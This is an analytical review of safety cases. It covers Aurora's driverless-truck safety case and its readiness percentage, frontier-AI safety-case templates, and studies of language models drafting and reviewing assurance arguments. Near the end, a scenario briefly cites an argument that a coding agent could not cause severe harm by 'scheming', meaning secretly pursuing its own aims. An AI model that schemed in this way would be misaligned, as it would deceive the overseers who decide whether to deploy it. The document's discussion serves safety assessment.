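The types overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend. They help an author notice, for example, that all the evidence comes from tests and none from experience in use, but they are little help in deciding whether the evidence is good.

### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at York, think that work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method. They criticise this template for leaving out an argument. It supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence of monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency procedure, but does not explain why those three would be enough.

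They are right about the diagram, although Goemans and colleagues give some of the reasoning in their text. The seven-day timetable from Barrett and colleagues supplies the missing step and shows why it was important. The claim depended on monitors detecting attacks within a day, but attacks of that kind have gone unnoticed for weeks.

A broader criticism is that these cases start at the end of development instead of the beginning. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of many careful design decisions, that tests are one part of the argument for its safety, and that nobody would accept an engine merely because it had not failed on the test stand. They argue that AI developers tend to train a model, look for problems and call it safe if they find none.

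Goemans and colleagues limited their template to the decision to deploy, and said that earlier decisions matter too. An inability argument also has some reason to leave out training, because a model that cannot hack is harmless in that respect however its developer trained it. But the evidence for inability is that some testers did not get the model to hack. Training records, such as whether the developer removed examples of attack code from the data, would differ far more from the existing evidence than another set of puzzles would, so by the rule for combining evidence they could add much more.

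Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by other researchers to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, since regulators adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, would like some reusable arguments to be standardised. Both have a point, because a standard argument saves each developer from making the same beginner's mistakes, but any error in it, such as the gap between "conventional" and "novel" attacks, would spread to every case that uses it.

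The most basic disagreement is about whether writing a safety case helps at all. Buhl and colleagues report an older criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described what engineers call paper safety.

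That reply defends the ideal, while Greenblatt worries about what companies will produce under commercial pressure. A list of test results can also mislead, because readers will supply their own argument for why the results are good enough, and nobody can review an argument that isn't written down. Buhl and colleagues make a related demand of companies that have published safety frameworks, which are general policies with capability thresholds. These companies must show that a model stayed below a threshold and also explain why a model below it is safe enough to release.

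## Aurora's driverless trucks: closing a safety case claim by claim

The confidence figures that Barrett and colleagues attached to the cyber template were hypothetical. Aurora Innovation, a self-driving technology company in Pittsburgh, spent two years publishing real figures for how much of its safety case for driverless freight trucks between Dallas and Houston was finished. Aurora promised not to start driverless service until the case was complete, and started on 27 April 2025.

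### Five claims and the hundreds below them

The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it, which Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) words roughly as follows:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something in it breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
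- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the "self-driving enterprise" is trustworthy.

The claim about continuous improvement depends on a separate log of issues, and depending on such a log is one of the traps Haddon-Cave described after the Nimrod accident. The claim about trustworthiness concerns the company rather than the truck. That makes sense, because the other claims depend on test results that Aurora's own staff produce, and a company that hid its failures could make any truck look proficient.

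The five claims come from a general framework, and Aurora selects the ones that apply to each use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with an operator ready to take over, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run.

### Who closes a claim

Aurora assigns each claim to a team. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes what happens next:

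1. The team defines early on what would satisfy the claim and what evidence that needs.
2. Teams from across the company assemble the evidence, such as road results, simulations or proof that a part has a backup.
3. A Safety Case Lead, an Aurora employee who assesses evidence, examines it and can ask for more.
4. Once the evidence meets expectations, Aurora closes the claim.

Setting the standard before the results arrive is a good safeguard, provided that nobody can quietly lower it afterwards.

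At Aurora, the team writes the safety case, the Safety Case Lead reviews it, and the Safety Review Board decides whether to approve it. The board is made up of senior leaders who get quarterly updates on the case, including its assumptions and open findings. They can approve the case, reject it, attach conditions or postpone the operation. These options are nearly a full set of dispositions, but they apply to the whole case rather than to individual claims.

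When a requirement fails its test, staff discuss the risk and then resolve it, reduce it or ask the board to accept it, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Accepting some remaining doubt is legitimate, but Aurora's description does not make clear whether the claim then counts as closed. If it does, a case that is 100 per cent complete could include known failures that executives had accepted.

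The board's members run departments such as software, hardware and operations, and each is responsible for the risks their department creates. They know the technology better than most outsiders would, but they also judge their own staff's work, for a launch that the company badly wanted. The chief executive, Chris Urmson, is ultimately accountable.

Aurora's leaders consider commercial performance and business and legal questions as well as the safety case when deciding whether to launch. Aurora rehearsed the whole process several times to make sure it would not produce a "go" when it shouldn't. Such a rehearsal is most useful if it includes a case that ought to fail.

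### The Autonomy Readiness Measure

Aurora reported its progress as the Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM), a weighted percentage of completeness across all the claims in the case for the Dallas to Houston route. Its published values include these:

| Date | ARM |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 44% |
| 30 June 2023 | 65% |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% |
| End of October 2024 | 97% |
| Reported on 12 February 2025 | 99% |
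| April 2025 | 100% |

In its *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023), Aurora expected to complete the case by the end of that year and launch by the end of 2024. Early progress made this look plausible. ARM rose by 21 points in the second quarter of 2023, and most of the work left in June was on the proficiency claims, according to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023). By mid-January 2024, a slide from Aurora (2024) showed ARM at 93 per cent. ARM had risen from 44 to 93 per cent in less than ten months, but the last seven points took another fifteen months. ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024) reported the resulting launch delay.

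Aurora (2024) explained the last three points on an investor call in autumn 2024. It had validated most highway driving, but still had to finish validating parts of the surface streets and some rare features of construction sites, and to close a few claims about the truck's redundant systems. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported ARM at 99 per cent, and the company closed the remaining software and vehicle claims in April.

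The redundant systems include backup brakes, steering and power. If the main system fails in an ordinary truck, the driver can respond, perhaps by steering onto the shoulder with the handbrake on, but a driverless truck depends on its backups. So some of the claims that mattered most to removing the driver were still open when ARM was at 97 per cent.

Aurora's 2023 letters do not give the weights. They describe ARM as a measure of completeness across claims, and as the percentage of work needed to get from a full set of driving features to being ready for launch. These descriptions do not quite fit together, because ARM was already at 44 per cent when Aurora completed the features at the end of March 2023. But the second suggests that the weights reflect effort. If so, a claim that takes a week to test would count for little, however many people could die if it were false.

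### A case that is 97 per cent complete

The following weights are invented. They represent the share of work that each group of claims requires in a driverless truck's safety case:

| Group of claims | Weight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The truck drives safely on highways. | 45 | Closed |
| The truck drives safely on surface streets. | 20 | Closed |
| The truck copes with misuse, hacking and collisions. | 12 | Closed |
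| The company deals with safety issues that people report. | 8 | Closed |
| The company trains its staff and audits its own work. | 12 | Closed |
| If the main brakes fail, the backup brakes stop the truck. | 3 | Open |

The weighted share is the total weight of the closed claims divided by the total weight of all the claims:

(45 + 20 + 12 + 8 + 12) / 100 = 97%

If the backup brakes do not work, a single brake failure at 65 miles an hour could kill someone, and nothing in the other five groups would prevent it. The figure would also be 97 per cent if the only open item were instead a training manual worth three points.

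Weighting claims by danger would help a little. If the brake claim counted for 30 points out of 100, the case would be 70 per cent complete without it, which looks more alarming. But a company with a pass mark of 65 could still launch. No weight below 100 reflects the importance of an essential claim, because the top claim fails without it.

The percentage also may not show how the unfinished work is distributed. If Aurora had 500 equally weighted claims and gave no credit for partial work, 97 per cent would mean 15 were open. With partial credit, all 500 could be open but nearly finished.

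Aurora avoided the worst of these problems by requiring 100 per cent before launch. At that threshold, a weighted percentage gives the same answer as a rule that any unresolved claim blocks the case, whatever the weights are. The company sensibly used the percentage to report progress and, in effect, the blocking rule to decide whether to launch. It kept to the rule even when that meant missing its planned launch date with only a few percentage points to go.

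The condition makes it matter more what counts as "closed". Aurora published ARM in letters to shareholders, next to its cash balance and launch date, so everyone who assessed a claim in the last months knew that investors were waiting for ARM to rise. The letters showed that it had reached 100, but not whether any Safety Case Lead had sent evidence back before then.

### The observer in the driver's seat

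The safety case that Aurora closed in April 2025 covered one route, in daylight and clear weather, with two types of trailer. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that the company put a person in the driver's seat less than three weeks after the launch. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips.

The request came from PACCAR, which made the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, wrote that PACCAR made it because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle. He was confident that the truck could operate safely without an observer, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. He wrote that Aurora agreed out of respect for a long-standing partner and that the observer would not operate the vehicle.

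PACCAR may have been worried about safety, legal liability or its reputation; Urmson's account is too short to tell which. Whatever its reason, PACCAR knew the truck's parts very well and objected to an arrangement that Aurora had rated as fully complete in its safety case. The objection was a possible defeater for the claims about the vehicle, and Aurora could have recorded it against those claims, along with the reasons for thinking that the prototype parts were safe enough. If Aurora did so, it has not published the entry. Moving the observer satisfied PACCAR but did not resolve the disagreement, and an observer who is not supposed to drive adds little protection unless they are allowed to intervene in an emergency.

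ARM could not have reflected any of this. It measured how much of the safety case Aurora itself considered finished, so an outsider's doubts would change the figure only if Aurora reopened a claim.

### New routes, weather and trucks

In 2023 Aurora proposed to analyse how each new route differed from existing ones and add tests for the differences, rather than starting again. The road from Fort Worth to El Paso, for example, passes an inland Border Patrol checkpoint at Sierra Blanca. Aurora worked out a procedure with the agency and took a truck through autonomously in early 2023. Building on existing routes saves a great deal of repeated work, but it depends on somebody noticing each difference that matters. A change in how local drivers merge is much harder to notice than a checkpoint.

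Aurora planned to add driving at night, in rain and in heavy wind in the second half of 2025. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) announced driverless trips on the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso that October. According to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), ten trucks were running in December, but the company then reduced the fleet, partly to free trucks for validating new routes. It also began supervised trips between Dallas and Laredo, with driverless validation to follow.

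A new truck model raises harder safety questions than a new road. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described plans for second-generation hardware on the International LT, a truck from a competitor of PACCAR, and by the summer Aurora (2026) had launched it. Many results about driving behaviour may still apply to the new truck, but a test of a Peterbilt's backup brakes is poor evidence about an International's. Aurora allows for this by tailoring a safety case whenever it adopts a new vehicle platform. Aurora plans to have hundreds of driverless trucks in 2026, so a mistake about which old results still apply would affect far more traffic than it would have when the company first launched driverless trucks.

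### What outsiders have examined

Aurora had two outside reviews before the launch. In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system, which includes how staff report concerns and who is responsible for a risk. Its auditors interviewed managers and randomly chosen employees, and concluded that the system was effective and went beyond industry guidance. The audit supports the claim about trustworthiness but was not a review of the safety case. Aurora's *3Q24 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reports that J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, two firms that train and assess truck drivers, judged the driving system as they would a human driver and found that it met or exceeded the standard. That is useful evidence of ordinary proficiency, but driving assessments do not normally test responses to failures such as a loss of power to the steering.

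Aurora also has a Safety Advisory Board of outside experts, including a former head of the American road safety regulator. The company meets them monthly for advice, but its internal board decides whether to launch. Aurora briefed federal and Texas officials before the launch, but the briefings were not a form of approval.

The first published outside review of the safety case itself came in 2026, when the trucks had been running for most of a year. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole case and examining in detail a sample of claims that its staff chose. They found the case well structured and actively maintained, and said that hard facts supported Aurora's claims.

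The sampling limits that conclusion. If reviewers pick 50 of 500 claims at random and one of the 500 is badly wrong, they have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They would do better to choose the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong. Edge Case may have done so, but its announcement does not say how many claims it sampled, which ones, or what it found about any of them. Aurora paid for the work, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports, but an approver at another company would probably still want a reviewer without that connection.

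Edge Case assessed Aurora's safety case against several benchmarks, including UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products. UL 4600 lists subjects that a safety case must address but does not set a pass mark for driving. It also calls for an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the same company as the people who wrote the case if sufficiently independent of them. Aurora's Safety Case Leads might qualify, depending on whom they report to. Aurora lists UL 4600 among the standards that apply to self-driving technology but does not claim to conform to it. Edge Case found the case "substantively aligned with industry best practices", which is weaker than finding that it meets the standard.

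No outsider has published a check of the ARM values, the weights behind them or the decision to close any particular claim before the launch. Nor has any outsider published a check of Urmson's statement that the trucks were safe without an observer despite the prototype parts. Aurora itself reports that no collisions were "attributed" to its system in the first 100,000 driverless miles, which is about the distance one long-haul driver covers in a year. Even if that report is right, the true rate could be as high as one such collision every 33,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence.

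Aurora studied 32 fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers on the Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded from its own simulations that the system would have prevented all 29. An outsider would need the crash data and the simulator to test this. The result also covers only human drivers' mistakes, so it is little evidence of whether the system would cause crashes that a human would have avoided.

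## Language models as drafters and reviewers of assurance cases

Aurora's staff had to gather evidence for hundreds of claims, and outside reviewers later examined a sample of them in detail. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over some of this work. Researchers have tried using them to write safety cases, look for defeaters, and review cases. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models exist now, so a low score in these experiments is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Several of the experiments also measure how closely a model's output resembles a person's, a weakness that using a better model would not fix.

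### Drafting a safety case for Baidu Apollo

In the 2025 conference paper *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand and then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write it again. The case covers the part of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. The researchers listed five functions of this software and put the word "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions, such as wrongly predicting an obstacle's future position. They derived four safety goals from these malfunctions, for instance that the car must not hit obstacles at an intersection. They then filled in three argument templates from AMLAS, a published method for writing safety cases about machine learning. The finished case has 38 elements, including 15 goals and 5 items of evidence.

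GPT-4o wrote the case ten times. For five runs the researchers gave it the templates, a worked example from another system, an explanation of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), formal rules for laying out the argument, and facts about Apollo. For the other five they gave it only a short request for a safety case in the form of a tree. Software then scored each version by its resemblance to the hand-built case, with 1 as the highest score:

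| Average score | With templates and facts | With a short request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| BLEU, which compares short runs of words | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity, which compares meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The difference between the columns is less informative than it looks. In the first five runs, the supplied facts included documents the researchers had produced while writing the case by hand, so GPT-4o was largely arranging their conclusions in a form they had chosen. In the other runs it had no template, and even an excellent case would have scored badly if its structure differed from the original. The researchers also asked whether a model can outperform human experts, but the scores can't show this, because a draft that improved on the original would lose points for the changes.

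The original could be improved. One requirement limits the average error in a predicted position to 0.001 metres, but nobody can predict to the nearest millimetre where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. The word "wrongly" also draws attention away from predictions that arrive late or not at all. A model that copied the millimetre requirement would score higher than one that corrected it. Two of the researchers rated the hand-built case close to the top mark on nine criteria, but they concede that Apollo's developers have not reviewed it.

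Odu and others developed the drafting method on published cases from several fields. They turn an argument pattern into formal rules, have GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fill in the blanks, and compare the result with the case people built from the same pattern. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool that does this and lets users refine the draft. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that Odu's group found the output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention.

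Filling in blanks is useful clerical work, but once a model has put a plausible hazard in every blank, GSN's "uninstantiated" marks disappear, even though nobody has checked that the hazards are real or that the list is complete. A company could keep the warning those marks gave by flagging every machine-written claim for review until a person has read it.

### Looking for defeaters

Language models may be safer for reviewing assurance cases than for writing them. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic braking works at night. The model replies that it does, thanks to infrared sensors, but the car has none. An engineer who believes this will have false confidence in the braking system. If the engineer asks only for possible defeaters, an invented fact creates false doubt instead, which makes people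 too cautious.

Viger's team tried this on two industrial cases, a 317-node case for an adaptive cruise control and a 506-node case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A node is any box in the diagram, such as a claim or an item of evidence. Three reviewers assessed the model's 171 defeaters. A useful defeater states what is wrong, where in the case the fault lies and why it matters. About 52 per cent of the defeaters were concrete on all three points, and about 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Most of the rest were too general on at least one point.

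Rohlinger and colleagues reprint one of the better defeaters, which is that the collider's protection relies entirely on a single system to detect when too much of the beam is escaping. Because this defeater specifies the system and the claim, an engineer can immediately check whether there is a second detector. A weaker defeater is that the cruise control's "black box" radar may not be effective, which doesn't identify any claim to check.

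Eight practitioners then used the method while developing assurance cases, and added about 32 per cent of the suggestions to them. Humans alone found about 23 per cent of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30 per cent. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after they had been through the case themselves. That order makes sense, because people who start from a model's list may stop looking when they reach the end of it. Viger's collaborators included staff of Critical Systems Labs, which has since built defeater generation into its software, so a trial by people with no stake in the method would be useful.

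An earlier test compared a model's objections with defeaters that people had already found. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes how researchers gave the model 58 statements from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider and asked what might be wrong with them. People then judged whether its answers matched the known defeaters completely, partly or not at all. The model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters", so it may have missed all or part of nearly half of them. Scoring by matches also gives no credit for good objections that people overlooked, which are the ones an engineer most needs from a second reader.

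### Grading the defeaters automatically

Somebody has to separate the useful defeaters from the others, and people do this inconsistently. Viger's reviewers marked each part of a defeater (what, where and why) as 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues compared the marks of two reviewers using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

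κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 per cent. Since both gave the top mark very often, chance alone would produce agreement of about 57 per cent:

κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

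The other kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.44. Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if most marks are the same, and the reviewers did agree that nearly every defeater gave some reason. But they disagreed about which reasons were specific enough to be worth an engineer's time.

Rohlinger and colleagues therefore trained software to do the marking, using the defeaters that the two reviewers agreed on. The software uses BERT, an older language model that converts text into lists of numbers, and a measure of how closely a defeater's wording matches the claim it attacks. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no missed items.

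For comparison with the high score, a program that gave every cruise control defeater the top mark for "why" would agree with the first reviewer on 55 of 75, or 73 per cent. Training on the defeaters that reviewers agreed on also favours the easy ones, whereas a company would most want help with the disputed ones. The marks measure how specific an objection is, not whether it is true, so a defeater about a failing infrared sensor could get full marks for a car that has no such sensor.

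### Four models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models review whole cases. They wrote a set of rules for each of the four review steps in the GSN standard, which run from understanding the argument to challenging it. Under these rules, the model identifies the faulty element, describes the fault and suggests a repair. It also rates the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (full of errors).

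Earlier experiments on finding defeaters had used OpenAI's GPT models, as Yu and colleagues note. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alongside DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The material was four published cases, including the Apollo case and one for a pump that gives patients painkillers, with a fifth as a worked example. The five had between 24 and 76 elements each, so even the largest was less than a sixth the size of the collider case. Each model reviewed each case on each of the four steps, five times over, with three kinds of prompt:

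4 models × 4 cases × 4 steps × 5 runs × 3 prompts = 960 reviews

The models' average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models disagreed about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. One model's rating was therefore almost useless for predicting another's, and a company that used only one model would get a verdict that depended on which model it chose.

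One of the researchers then scored all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages across the three measures were:

| Model | Plain request | With step-by-step rules | With rules and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

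Adding the rules made more difference than changing the model. With rules and an example, DeepSeek-R1 scored well for informativeness (about 1.2) but worse for usefulness (2.7), a gap that the averages hide. Its reviews were full of specific comments, many of which did not help the author much.

One reason is that the models had only the text of each case, not the documents it cites, and they wrongly reported those documents as problems. A company could supply the files. Without them, a model has the same handicap as the QinetiQ staff who signed off the Nimrod case without reading the reports.

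The models also missed faults that were visible in the text. All four overlooked some undeveloped goals, which have no argument beneath them, and some duplicate labels, though they consistently found at least half of the duplicates. In the pump's case, two different goals are labelled G3. The first, about giving too much of the drug, has no support, as DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported, although the second has evidence under it. A short conventional program could list every duplicate label and unsupported goal in the file, so a language model is a poor choice for that job.

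On the Apollo case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same testing logs support two claims, one about design and one about operation, and that the logs may be inadequate if they do not cover both. This objection applies to any evidence used for two claims, but it does show a reviewer which evidence to check.

Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the faults in the four cases, so they could not calculate what share the models found. They conclude that human reviewers are still needed. A single assessor scored the models' reviews after agreeing guidelines with a senior colleague. Another assessor might well have scored them differently, just as Viger's reviewers disagreed with each other.

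### Whether resemblance shows that an argument is sound

Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA, looked for scientific evidence to support the enthusiasm for language models in certification. They found 14 works, eight of which reported some test of whether the method was effective. In four works, the researchers asked a model questions about the notation, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals on the internet, and knowing them is only weak evidence of skill in safety engineering.

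In six works, researchers checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might be repeating text it had already seen. They add that the examples were small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Their main objection is that nobody had shown the examples were good ones to copy. The Apollo case supports this objection, since a model that reproduced it perfectly would include the millimetre requirement. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

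They also question the value of some defeaters. Published examples include ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, that a competent hazard analysis should already have found. A team that skips part of the hazard analysis because a model will look for defeaters later has replaced one check with another and may be no safer.

They suggest that if a model has absorbed common types of objection from its training data, a printed checklist of those types might help engineers as much and cost far less. Viger reports that the model found defeaters practitioners had missed, but those practitioners had no such checklist. A trial with three groups of engineers, one unaided, one with a checklist and one with a model, would show how much the model itself adds.

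Part of Graydon and Lehman's critique is too sweeping. They say language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, text produced without regard for the truth. This is a good reason to distrust a model's claim that a system is safe. It matters less for a defeater, because an engineer can check whether the collider has a second beam detector, however the question arose. Their survey, published in May 2025, also predates Yu and colleagues' experiment and the models of 2026.

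Graydon and Lehman's central objection still applies to newer models because it is about people. Supervising a model is a different job from working out an argument, and they say that nobody knows how well people supervise models. In their view "the thinking is the hard part", and a model may save little work beyond typing.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Fluent drafts may encourage it, because readers often take clear prose and tidy structure as signs of careful work. Poor human drafts tend to have visible gaps and contradictions, but a model can produce a complete diagram, with a confidently worded sentence in every box, for a system that nobody has analysed.

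Yu and colleagues name automation bias as a risk but did not test whether people became less careful when a model helped them. In Viger's user study, practitioners rejected about two-thirds of the suggestions, which is somewhat reassuring. But each suggestion meant more work for them, and people may be less critical of a draft that indicates the work is finished.

The harm could come from what a model leaves out as well as from what it writes. In an invented example, a case has 20 faults, and a reviewer working alone finds 14 of them, or 70 per cent. A model flags 12, and the reviewer confirms all of those. If the reviewer examines the rest of the case as carefully as before, the expected total is:

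12 + (0.70 × 8) = 17.6 faults

If the reviewer takes the absence of a flag as a good sign and finds only 10 per cent of the other eight, it is:

12 + (0.10 × 8) = 12.8 faults

The model's help has then made the review worse. The break-even point is 25 per cent, so a reviewer could be less than half as alert as usual to unflagged faults and still gain from the model. But a company can't tell which side of that point its reviewers are on unless it occasionally plants faults and counts how many they find.

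Government lawyers face a similar problem when models draft regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay by a lawyer, argues that staff must review the output rigorously and that agencies must design their procedures so that this review "actually takes place". The Nimrod project had a reviewer, a plan and regulations, but the review still did not take place. A procedure could require reviewers to write down their understanding of the argument before they see the model's comments, and to record at least one reason for each claim they accept.

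The effort of writing a case may also be valuable in itself. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks whether people produce good cases and inform decision-makers because they struggle, or produce good cases despite the struggle. If the struggle helps, a team that has a model write the case gets the document without the understanding. If it doesn't, the model removes a nuisance. Each view is probably right for some tasks. Renumbering 500 goals teaches an engineer nothing, but trying to work out why a brake test supports a claim about toddlers may reveal that the test doesn't support the claim.

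### Testing whether the approver understands the case

Barrett and colleagues want approvers to write a short case about their own understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, lists four things that this case must cover:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence
- the system and the surroundings in which people will use it
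- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the framing, meaning why the organisation is asking this question and not another

The framing matters because an approver may fully understand a case and still be answering the wrong question. The approver should be able to reason about each of the four, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and say how it could be revised, which makes 20 combinations to demonstrate.

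Nobody can master every part of a large case, so approvers may rely on other people's knowledge if they give reasons for trusting it. They list whatever they do not understand, and each entry works like a review flag on their own knowledge. They do not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on something they do not understand, they must learn it, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.

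The proposed tests include having approvers retell part of the diagram as a story in their own words, defend the case without AI, and respond to machine output that is plausible but logically flawed. The last test would measure automation bias directly. If an approver accepts the flawed output, their agreement with the rest of the case is little evidence that it is sound.

Barrett and colleagues tried the approach in two scenarios. In the first, the head of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people, wants its programmers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the domain expert and decision-maker, with support from a research lead and the method's developer. They started from a published argument by Google DeepMind that its model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its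 own. The argument was of limited use to RobotCorp because it covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. It also concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

The team could not make a convincing case for deploying the agent as first proposed. They limited its use to product development, added controls, and asked whether to invest in further controls and evidence rather than whether to deploy it. This sensible result shows why the framing of the question belongs on the list. A team that treated the original question as fixed would have felt pressure to lower its standards until it could justify deployment.

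The second scenario stress-tested the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. The team sketched what an approver would have to understand and identified some of the less well justified steps. Because there was no specific system to examine, they had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence than in the RobotCorp scenario.

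These trials show that people can fill in the forms and that doing so can change a decision. Nobody took the tests, so the trials don't show whether the tests can distinguish an approver who understands the case from one who doesn't. The RobotCorp team also lacked real evidence about its new controls and did not analyse residual risk and confidence. Even so, while preparing the statements, team members had to admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write, and an executive who first sees a case at the approval meeting will probably have many more.

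Barrett and colleagues leave open how far people can rely on someone else's trust in an assurance case. A chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the engineers in turn rely on a language model's draft, everyone may have a reason for their trust even though nobody has examined the argument.

### How much reading a case requires

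The appeal of machine review is easy to understand from the hours involved. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each node of the collider case, which is an assumption, the total is:

506 nodes × 15 minutes = 7,590 minutes ≈ 127 hours

That is just over three 40-hour weeks for one person. The cruise control case would take about 79 hours. Neither figure includes much time for reading the underlying documents, and Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case can refer to nearly 400 of them. Reading those at an hour each would take another ten weeks.

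If a model flagged one node in five, about 101 in the collider case, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each flagged node and 5 on each of the other 405. This would take 59 hours, less than half the original time, and a person would still see every claim. Reading only the flagged nodes would take 25 hours, but nobody would read the rest. Reviewers should also give the full 15 minutes to any claim that is essential to the top claim, whether or not the model flags it.

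Checking the defeaters adds less work than one might expect. Rohlinger and colleagues' data include 97 for the collider. At 5 minutes each, engineers would need about 8 hours to read them. If they kept 32 per cent, as Viger's practitioners did, they would have 31 useful objections, or one for about every 16 minutes of reading. That time is worthwhile if even one of the objections prevents an accident.

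### Flags that a model can raise but should not clear

The experiments give some support for using models to raise several kinds of flag:

| Flag | Evidence that a model can help | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible defeater | Practitioners added about a third of those in Viger's study. | An engineer who knows the system answers it. |
| Ambiguous claim | All four of Yu and colleagues' models found some. | The author rewords it and a reviewer accepts the new wording. |
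| Evidence that may not fit the claim | DeepSeek-R1 found a candidate in the Apollo case. | A reviewer opens the evidence and compares it with the claim. |
| Claim affected by a change | Viger's early tests worked for very restricted changes, such as corrections of typing errors. | A reviewer compares the old and new versions. |

Missing support and duplicate labels are better left to conventional software, which can also confirm that an author has repaired them.

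Viger's argument about false doubt applies only to raising flags. A flag that a model raises wrongly takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, though many such flags could lead reviewers to ignore them. If a model wrongly clears a flag, a real fault may reach the approver marked as resolved, as the risk of a fuel fire on the Nimrod did when it was rated "Tolerable". A clean review from a model should not be enough to clear anything, since all four of Yu and colleagues' models failed to detect goals with nothing under them.

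To clear a flag, a reviewer also has to make a judgement that patterns in the text can't settle, such as whether the dummy in the brake test resembled the patients in the corridor or how many collisions a hospital should accept. The reviewer then has to answer for that judgement, and a model can't be held responsible in this way even if it can write the reasons.

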